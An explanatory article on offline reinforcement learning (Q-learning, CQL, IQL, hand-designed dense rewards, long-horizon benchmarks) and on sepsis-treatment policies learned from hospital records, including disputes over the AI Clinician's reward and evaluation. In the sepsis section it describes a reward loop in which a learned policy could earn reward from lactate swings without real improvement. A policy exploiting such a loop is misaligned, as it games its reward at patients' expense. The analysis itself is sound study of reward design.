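# Offline reinforcement learning and the cost of designing dense rewards by hand

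## Learning from recorded data, and what the reward contributes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and takes no new actions until training is over. Most offline methods need a numerical reward for every recorded step, and somebody has to decide what those rewards should be. A reward that marks only final success is usually easy to write down, but one that gives useful feedback along the way takes expert knowledge, extra measurement and a lot of correction. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how an offline method uses the reward.

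### States, actions and rewards

At any moment the environment is in some state s, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the objects in front of it, or a patient's latest vital signs. The learner takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the learner receives a reward r. These four items make up one transition. The transitions of a single attempt, in order, form a trajectory. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward function as defining what the agent should do and the learning algorithm as determining how to do it.

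The policy should maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.81 today.

Most of the methods below work by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q-values obey a recursion:

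Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. (If the outcome of an action is partly random, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states.) Q-learning uses this recursion for training. It computes the right-hand side, called the target, from its current estimates, moves Q(s, a) towards the target, and repeats this over many transitions. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. Real problems have far too many states for a table, so the estimates are usually stored in a neural network, which causes most of the problems described later.

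### The cost of practice

Ordinary reinforcement learning gathers its own data by repeatedly running the current policy, recording what happens and updating the policy. This is easy in a video game but slow and laborious on physical machines. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a form of Q-learning that works from camera images to teach robot arms a single skill, picking unfamiliar objects out of a bin. Seven arms made about 580,000 grasp attempts. Kalashnikov and colleagues give the collection time as several weeks in one passage, and as four months with about 800 robot hours in another. People replaced the objects every four hours during business hours.

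A policy trained only on the 580,000 recorded grasp attempts succeeded on 87% of grasps with objects that were absent from training. Another 28,000 attempts, made by the policy as it continued to learn, raised the figure to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that this extra practice, which a purely offline method doesn't get, let the policy quickly correct over-optimistic extrapolations.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that robot trials generally take time, equipment, energy and human effort for supervision and resets, and that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. In medicine, danger is a bigger obstacle than expense. Levine and colleagues rule out treating patients with a half-trained policy, but hospitals already hold long records of what physicians did and how patients fared, which is why sepsis treatment became an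 early application of offline reinforcement learning.

Another, more hopeful reason is that a learner that works from recordings can recombine them. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably work out how to make a soup with onions and carrots without any new attempts.

### Two recordings and one goal

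A small example shows how recombination works and what the reward contributes. The states are S, T, B, a goal and a dead end. The dataset holds two trajectories, one from S through B to the dead end and the other from T through B to the goal. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Start at B. Moving from B to the goal earns 1 and nothing follows, so Q(B, to goal) = 1. Moving into the dead end earns nothing, so Q(B, to dead end) = 0. Now step back to S. The move from S to B earns 0 immediately, but it leads to a place where the best recorded action is worth 1:

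Q(S, to B) = 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9

A policy that follows the highest Q-values therefore goes from S to B and on to the goal, even though no recorded trajectory follows that whole path and the only one that began at S failed.

| Recorded step | Reward | Q-value | Q-value with the rewards erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B to dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T to B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
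| B to goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers call this "stitching". Behaviour cloning, which is supervised imitation of the recorded actions, doesn't do it. At B the data contain one step towards the goal and one into the dead end, so a policy that copies them goes wrong half the time. Picking the best whole trajectory doesn't help at S either, since the data contain only one trajectory through S, and its return is 0.

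Now erase the single 1. Every target becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0, every Q-value is 0, and nothing separates the two actions at B. The states and actions are all still there, and a program could still learn from them that B connects to both exits. It just has no grounds for preferring one. (On larger datasets a method can sometimes do well with wrong rewards, because the recordings and the method's own caution already steer it.)

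In this example, a reward on one transition was enough. Nobody had to specify the value of being at B, because the recursion computed it. The case for a more elaborate reward has to come from problems that arise at larger scale.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Suppose B has a third exit that no recorded trajectory takes. A table would have no entry for that exit, but a neural network returns a number for any state and action, so here it extrapolates. Suppose it returns 1.5. The maximum in the Q-learning target is now 1.5, so Q(S, to B) becomes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is higher than any return possible in this world. The learned policy therefore goes to B and takes the untested exit.

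Extrapolation errors push value estimates upward, because the maximum over actions skips estimates that are too low and selects those that are too high, which are then copied back into the values of earlier states. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors when the agent tries the overrated action, gets a lower reward than expected and reduces its estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so the error remains.

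This is one form of distribution shift, the mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those that the learned policy would produce. The mismatch in actions affects the training of Q-values, while the mismatch in states causes trouble later, when the policy is deployed and drifts into situations that the dataset doesn't cover.

Imitation also suffers from the second problem, even with perfect teachers. Levine and colleagues give the standard result for a cloned policy that is trained only on optimal actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best general guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner could instead visit states with its own policy and obtain the right action there, the guarantee would grow only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are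 10 and 0.1. These are worst cases, but the gap arises because one mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where another mistake is more likely.

### Two cures: pessimism and staying inside the data

The usual response to overrated actions is pessimism, the practice of assigning low value to actions that the dataset does not support. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, does this with one extra term in the training loss:

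loss = α · (average Q of the actions the policy favours − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared gap between Q and its target)

The second part is ordinary Q-learning. The first part, weighted by α, lowers the values of whatever actions currently look attractive and raises those of the actions in the data. These effects cancel where the two sets of actions coincide, but where the policy favours an unrecorded action, such as the third exit at B, its value is only lowered. Kumar and colleagues prove that for a large enough α the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value, and that the necessary α shrinks as the amount of data grows. Somebody must still choose α. If it is too small, the overestimates return, and if it is too large, the policy stays too close to the recorded behaviour.

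*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced a different approach, implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never estimates the value of an unrecorded action. IQL is still a regular baseline, and many experiments on reward labels use it as the learner, so it is worth explaining in full.

IQL trains a second function, V(s), alongside Q(s, a). V(s) stands in for the troublesome maximum. It should come out close to the value of the best action that the dataset contains for state s. The device for this is an asymmetric squared loss, the expectile loss:

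L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

In this formula, u is an error, 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the error is negative and 0 otherwise, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. Positive errors get weight τ and negative ones get weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, and minimising the loss gives an ordinary average. With τ = 0.9 a positive error counts nine times as much as a negative one, so the result moves towards the top of the range.

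The first step fits V by minimising, over the states and actions in the dataset,

average of L( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

The calculation of V(B) uses only the two recorded actions at B, which have values 1 and 0, and not the untested exit. With τ = 0.5, V(B) converges to the average, 0.5. With τ = 0.9 it converges to 0.9, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches 1, the maximum over the recorded actions.

The second step fits Q by minimising, over recorded transitions,

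average of ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

This is the Q-learning update with V(s′) in place of the maximum. Without a separate V, applying the asymmetric loss directly to the Q-target would overvalue actions that sometimes lead somewhere good by chance, because an upper expectile gives more weight to good outcomes. The plain squared error in the second step averages over chance, and the asymmetry in the first applies only to the choice among actions. Kostrikov and colleagues alternate the two steps and, for stability, compute the first from a slowly updated copy of the Q-network.

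The third step extracts a policy π. It maximises, over recorded states and actions,

average of exp( β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a | s)

The term log π(a | s) alone would give behaviour cloning, which makes the recorded actions likely. The exponential in front weights each action. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the benchmark for its state, and β, which is zero or larger, sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight. At B, with β = 3, the step to the goal gets about twenty times the weight of the step into the dead end, so the policy takes the step to the goal about 95% of the time. With β = 0, all weights equal 1 and the policy goes back to choosing each step half the time.

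If all rewards are zero, Q and V are zero everywhere, every weight is exp(0) = 1, and IQL becomes behaviour cloning. Any improvement IQL makes over imitation therefore depends on the reward labels.

The method has its own parameters to tune. The example favours it because the good and bad actions at B occur equally often. If only one recording in ten took the good exit, τ = 0.9 would give V(B) = 0.5. A rare good action needs a τ closer to 1, which makes the optimisation harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 and β = 10 on maze tasks, and τ = 0.7 and β = 3 on simulated running and hopping. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) notes that choosing τ without trying the policy out is still an open problem, because the best value varies with the task and the dataset.

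How much offline reinforcement learning adds to imitation depends on the recordings, and stitching helps most when they contain no good solution. Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL on D4RL, a 2020 collection of offline datasets that was long the field's standard benchmark. On its nine locomotion datasets, many of which include near-optimal attempts, cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories scored 666 points in total, against 692 for IQL and 699 for CQL. In the Ant Maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, and for the larger mazes few or no recordings show a good route from start to finish. Plain behaviour cloning scored 0 on both datasets for the largest maze, where 100 would mean reaching the goal every time. CQL scored about 15 on each, and IQL scored 40 and 48.

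### What a dense reward can still do

The rewards in the example at B were sparse, with 1 for the outcome and 0 for everything else. A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps, before anyone knows the outcome. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the standard example of each: a dense reward proportional to the distance to the goal, and a sparse reward that is constant everywhere except at the goal. Reward shaping supplements the reward terms that measure the outcome with terms that guide learning.

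A reward can be given at every step without being dense in this sense. For the Ant Maze tasks, Kostrikov and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward, so the agent received −1 for each step until it reached the goal, whether or not the step was in the right direction. Such constants can still affect performance. Kalashnikov and colleagues penalised their robots 0.05 per time step to encourage quicker grasps. In a comparison on the same 580,000 recordings, with camera images as the only input, the penalty raised grasp success from 53% to 63%. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, another way to favour speed, reduced success to 28%.

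The best-known argument for dense rewards is that they help an agent explore. An agent that starts out acting more or less at random may never reach the goal, and a sparse reward then gives it nothing to learn from, whereas a reward for getting closer guides it towards the goal. This argument doesn't apply offline, because the dataset is fixed and no reward can make the program collect better data. Levine and colleagues note that if the dataset contains no path to success, it may be impossible to discover one. Yet Lee, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still count sparse rewards among the central difficulties of learning to reach a goal offline. Two mechanisms support their view.

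The first is the length of the chain. A sparse reward comes at the end of a trajectory, and its value has to be passed back one estimate at a time. With γ = 0.99, a state 500 steps from the goal is worth about 0.0066, and one wasted step changes that by roughly 0.00007. A neural network's ordinary errors can easily exceed this difference, and they add up as value is passed back. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect with an artificial combination lock, a row of states in which one of two actions is correct and a mistake sends the agent back to the start. They varied the row from 256 to 4,096 states and compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before using an estimate. On the longest row, the second version has to pass value back about 64 times instead of thousands. One-step learning deteriorated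 faster as the row grew, and its Q-values were less accurate, increasingly so for states further from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues shortened the chain by changing the algorithm and left the reward alone, so their experiment supports the case for dense rewards only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, and has a simple limiting case. A common form of shaping picks a function Φ that scores states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. Let Φ be the true value of each state under the best policy. In the small example, that is 0.9 for S and T, 1 for B, and 0 for the goal and the dead end, where the episode is over. The step from S to B now earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the step from B to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The step from B into the dead end earns 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The mistake is now penalized immediately, so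 a program that considers only the next reward will act perfectly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) states a general theorem of this kind, that when a reward is dense enough in the paper's technical sense, the policy that takes the best immediate reward is optimal.

However, anyone who could write down this Φ would already have solved the problem. A hand-written dense reward approximates Φ, and the approximation is good to the extent that the designer understands the task.

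A dense reward can also rank failures. If the second recording in the example instead breaks off one step early, at a place C right beside the goal, the dataset contains no successes. Every trajectory then scores 0 under the sparse reward, just as if the data had no reward labels. A reward for getting closer to the goal scores the step from B to C higher than the step into the dead end, so the learned policy will at least go from S to C. It still won't have learned the last step, because no recording includes it.

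The designer supplies this information. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping* trains its dense reward to rank trajectories in the same order as the sparse one, which is a sensible safeguard when some attempts succeed. When all of them fail, there is no order to preserve, and the ranking depends on the designer's belief that closer is better. If a wall stands between C and the goal, that belief is false, and offline training includes no attempt that would reveal the error. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) derives denser rewards automatically. It treats the combination of delayed rewards, offline training and non-expert data as the hardest setting for such methods, and describes designing dense rewards by hand as tedious, unreliable or infeasible in complex environments.

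### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

The benchmarks have changed since IQL appeared. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the standard D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024, although *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) still reports results on them alongside the newer and harder OGBench. In OGBench, simulated robots must cross large mazes, rearrange cubes and solve button puzzles. The original version tests whether a policy can reach any goal the tester names. Another version has one fixed goal per task, and its transitions carry a "semi-sparse" reward that reflects progress on the task, according to *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

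More data has not been enough to solve hard tasks. Park and colleagues generated up to a billion transitions for each of four hard OGBench tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also made learning easier by providing exact positions instead of camera images and recordings with broad coverage. They trained four standard methods, among them IQL and a modern form of behaviour cloning. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. The strongest conventional method they scaled up still fell short with networks of up to 591 million parameters. Shortening the chain of steps did help, either by adding up several recorded rewards at a time or by having one policy set intermediate goals for another. Their own method, SHARSA, does both and was the only one to make progress on every task, though it did not master the full set.

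*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, September 2026) extends this idea. Its method, DCRL, repeatedly halves a recorded stretch until it reaches single steps, then learns the values of the short pieces before the long ones. A stretch of 1,024 steps needs ten rounds of halving. A second training objective stitches together pieces from different trajectories, as in the S, T and B example. The table gives success rates in per cent on five long tasks.

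| Task | Behaviour cloning | IQL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 3 | 42 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 5 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 6 | 0 | 17 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 41 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 16 | 55 | 64 |

Offline methods are getting better at navigation and puzzles, but they still struggle to handle several objects in sequence. On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop where the robot must complete four subtasks in a row, DCRL finished all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best earlier method that Jeon and Lee tried. DCRL also assumes that an action always has the same effect. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies cases where cutting trajectories into shorter pieces discards information that no algorithm can recover.

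Both of the large comparisons used sparse rewards that nobody had to design. The goal was a state, so the simulator's exact record of positions was enough to check whether the robot had reached it. Hospital charts and videos of robots at work don't include such a record.

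## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages the body's organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, intravenous fluids alone can't restore blood pressure, so doctors add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance of fluids and vasopressors is debated. Too little treatment leaves organs short of blood, while excess fluid can build up in the tissues and harm them. A program can't experiment on patients, so it has to learn from hospital records, which cover a wide range of doses because doctors vary a lot in how they treat sepsis.

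### Four-hour steps and 25 treatments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) uses the records of 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called the AI Clinician, built using 17,083 admissions from the same database. The two teams shared members and set up the problem in nearly the same way.

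Both teams cut each record into four-hour steps, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. Each step holds 48 measurements, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient was on a ventilator. Raghu and colleagues fed these numbers directly to a neural network that estimates Q-values. Komorowski and colleagues grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as one state.

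The action is a pair of doses, the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose within the four hours. Each has five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the recorded doses, which gives 25 possible treatments. The policy does not control antibiotics or any other care. The AI Clinician ignores transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, which is a crude form of pessimism.

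Clustering looks like a technical detail, but it can decide which treatment a patient gets. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a sepsis policy on 100 clusters, then repeated the clustering from four other random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. (Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team were among the co-authors.)

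### Rewarding survival, or signs of recovery

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient is alive after 90 days. The final step of a trajectory earns +100 if so and −100 if not, and every earlier step earns 0.

Raghu and colleagues added a reward at each step, built from two indicators. The SOFA score rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, where higher is worse. Lactate is a substance that accumulates in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The reward for an intermediate step is

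r = C₀ · 1(SOFA unchanged and above 0) + C₁ · (change in SOFA) + C₂ · tanh(change in lactate)

with C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. The term 1(…) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The last step earns +15 for survival and −15 for death.

Take an invented patient whose SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 in four hours while lactate falls from 4.0 to 3.5 millimoles per litre:

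r = 0 − 0.125 × 2 − 2 × tanh(−0.5) = −0.25 + 0.92 = 0.67

The reward is positive even though organ failure got worse, because with these constants a half-unit fall in lactate outweighs a seven-point rise in SOFA. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) weights the same two indicators differently and also penalizes the current SOFA score at every step. Under that reward, the same four hours count as a clear failure.

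| Reward | SOFA level | SOFA change | Lactate change | Outcome | Invented step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | none | none | none | ±100 | 0 |
| Raghu and colleagues | −0.025 if unchanged and above 0 | −0.125 per point | −2 × tanh | ±15 | +0.67 |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | −0.1 per point | −1 per point | −2 × tanh | ±25 | −1.88 |

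Choosing SOFA and lactate from everything in a chart took medical knowledge, and so did choosing 90-day survival as the outcome that matters. Raghu and colleagues chose the constants by experiment rather than from medicine, trying several sets and settling on one that kept the intermediate rewards small next to the final one. They added tanh because the largest lactate changes were far bigger than the average, and they found that final rewards of ±15 helped keep the network stable. They based the dose levels on the statistics of past prescriptions.

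Because tanh caps the reward or penalty for a one-step change in lactate, a sharp rise followed by a gradual fall can produce a net gain. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the reward drops by 2.0. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, each fall adds 1.5. Lactate is back at its starting level, but the net gain is about 4, more than a quarter of the reward for survival. Shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) avoids such loops because the rises and falls cancel. Whether a learned policy can exploit the loop depends on whether any doses in the data produce such swings.

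A subtler problem with SOFA is that its cardiovascular component depends on the vasopressor dose, as *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the invented patient's doctor had just started a vasopressor, some of the two-point rise would reflect the treatment itself, and the reward would penalize the policy for giving the drug whether or not it helped.

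Reward formulas also pick up errors when they are copied. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts Raghu and colleagues' constants, but its printed formula has −2 instead of −0.125, which gives SOFA sixteen times the intended weight. The 2022 formula, as printed, subtracts the later lactate value from itself, which always gives zero. These are probably only misprints, but a program containing either would run without an error message.

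Designers still disagree about what form the reward should take. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that outcome-only rewards are simpler and harder to get wrong, but learning from them takes more data. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) uses changes in SOFA and in lactate as separate rewards, which avoids fixing their relative weights. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) removes lactate from the reward and instead sets a safety limit for it of 8.5 millimoles per litre. It keeps SOFA in the reward and adds a penalty for vasopressor use. If its version of SOFA scores vasopressors in the usual way, the reward penalises their use twice.

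### What the studies claimed

Raghu and colleagues' learned policy used vasopressors sparingly, as the physicians did. For patients with SOFA scores between 5 and 15, mortality was lowest when the physicians' doses matched the policy's. This did not hold for scores above 15, and the team advised against relying on the policy for those patients. In a companion paper, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), the same group estimated that a learned policy could cut hospital mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points.

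Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units across the United States. They estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under its advice. Mortality was again lowest when the doctors' doses matched the system's recommendations. Imperial College London's news release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

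If survival earns 100 and death −100, an average of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die, or fewer after accounting for discounting. 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. If the estimate is right, changing the doses of two long-established kinds of treatment would more than halve deaths from sepsis. An effect that large is a good reason to look closely at how the team arrived at the estimate.

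### Estimating a policy's value without running it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. The usual tool is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. A patient's weight is a product over all steps:

weight = product of [ probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that the doctors take it ]

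The estimate is the average of the patients' weighted returns. With enough data and correct probabilities for the doctors' choices, it gives the right answer. But each patient's weight is a product over every step of the stay, so a single zero removes the patient from the calculation. A policy that always recommends exactly one treatment gives probability 0 to the other 24, so this happens whenever the doctors chose differently at even one step. Even a policy that agreed with the doctors at 80% of steps would match them throughout a typical 13-step stay only about 5% of the time.

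Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero under their learned policy. Those 25 had short stays, averaging 3.7 steps. Only 167 patients had a weight above zero under a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice.

For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues had the AI Clinician take the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Every patient then keeps some weight. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other treatments, each has a probability of about 0.0004, so a patient who received one of them still gets very little weight.

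The alternative is to build a model of how patients respond and run the new policy inside it. The resulting estimates are steadier but can be far too optimistic. In Gottesman and colleagues' set-up, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 50. The policy that did best in the model scored about 70 there, which would mean no deaths and much shorter stays. Raghu and colleagues combined a model with importance weights, and warned that the estimate often rested on the model alone where their policy disagreed with the doctors.

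A dense reward helps here because each step has its own reward, so an evaluator can learn something from a few matching steps without needing a whole matching stay. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where a policy could earn a reward each time blood glucose stays in range. For sepsis, though, an estimate built this way measures SOFA and lactate, and predicts survival only as well as they do.

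### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. An analysis that doesn't fully account for how sick each patient was can therefore make treatment look harmful, a problem statisticians call confounding. The state can include measured severity, but doctors also act on things they notice at the bedside that aren't in the database, and no statistical test can establish that the database contains every relevant reason for their decisions. Better reward labels don't solve this, because even a perfectly accurate record of who survived doesn't show whether the treatment was the cause.

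Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died, which led the policies to recommend an option that doctors had rarely or never tried. A policy that controlled only when to put patients on a breathing tube did so far more often than doctors, because it had learned to identify patients who needed more care and had no other treatment to give them.

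Confounding also undermines the finding that mortality is lowest where doctors' doses match the policy's. Gottesman and colleagues made the same plots for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Both produced the same U shape, with the fewest deaths where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable. The plots mostly reflect how ill patients are when they get very large doses.

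### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published a detailed critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They started from a result in the original paper that, in most of the 500 candidate models Komorowski and colleagues had built, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors' treatment decisions.

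Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that the score for the no-drug policy comes only from patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They added that this bias can't explain the AI Clinician's own score, because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This is a fair answer to the specific charge, but it means conceding that the method, which also produced the AI Clinician's score, can rank a plainly dangerous policy above current care. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same flaw and uses no such estimates.

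The two sides also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, using one-hour steps. For one patient, the policy suggested no treatment while blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours. They blamed the lack of a short-term reward for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a narrower group, and that one hand-picked patient proves nothing. They also cited trials in which treatment aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival.

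A single patient is weak evidence. The point about short-term targets is a serious argument against dense rewards in medicine, and that argument applies equally to the SOFA and lactate reward, which Komorowski and Celi helped design.

Jeter and colleagues' criticism of the four-hour time step is stronger. In that time, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The averaged record then shows a patient with normal blood pressure on a vasopressor, and a program may learn that patients with normal blood pressure need the drug. The reply acknowledges that four hours is coarse and calls it a compromise with the available data.

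To defend the model, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient trajectories under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This shows the model reproduces what doctors did, but doesn't test its predictions for treatments they seldom chose. In about a third of the 750 states, 5% or fewer of the recorded decisions matched the AI Clinician's recommendation. Komorowski and colleagues also say in their reply that the system is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

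### When to start vasopressin

Doctors treating septic shock normally start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second, vasopressin, but there is little evidence on when to add it. In the most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) address this narrower question with a policy trained on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Each step lasts one hour, and the only decision is whether to start vasopressin. The reward combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and norepinephrine dose.

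The researchers then applied the policy to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the policy's, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

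Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined the reward, which subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose. Its designers chose these weights without calibrating them against data. A trajectory can last 120 hours, so twenty hours of falling doses can offset the penalty for a death. Vasopressin is known to reduce the need for norepinephrine, but Murray and colleagues cite only low-certainty evidence from trials that it reduces mortality. The reward may therefore have favoured vasopressin for an effect that doctors already knew about, which could partly explain the figure of 87%.

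In Kalimouttou and colleagues' own checks, the result depended heavily on such choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they weighted every part of the reward equally or when they used two-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 shrank the reduction in the odds of death to 9%, and the margin of error included no effect. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights make death count for even less, and suggest testing a reward in which the smaller terms can never outweigh death.

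Confounding also remains a concern. For example, the records don't include when doctors brought the source of infection under control. An unrecorded factor associated with both following the policy and dying, each by a ratio of about 1.46 to 1, could explain the whole association between the two.

### Trials at the bedside

Studies of the AI Clinician in hospitals have been small. *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study by Imperial College London with 15 planned participants. A registry entry on Veeva describes another with 64 participants, in which intensive-care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time. Neither study randomly assigns patients to be treated with or without the system's advice, so they can't show whether the advice saves lives.

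*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimates the policy value of its AI's recommendations, but also judges them against expert opinion. Experts rated the treatments on a grid of doses, and the study compared how often critical care physicians chose the top-rated treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following the AI. This comparison is cleaner, but it can't reveal a treatment that is better than the experts realise.

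Randomised trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, but not the system itself. In June 2026, researchers in Australia and New Zealand published a trial of 1,000 patients with septic shock that compared less fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. A hospital doctor commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that 90-day mortality did not differ between the groups. A policy that tailors doses to each patient could still help, but the trial does not support the idea that a general shift from fluids to vasopressors would save many lives.

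*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of when to start vasopressin. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate each month between starting it when the norepinephrine-equivalent dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and when it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the trial compares two fixed thresholds, it can show whether starting earlier helps, but not whether a learned policy picks the right moment for each patient. In December 2025, FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* listed it as ongoing, with results due by the end of July 2027.

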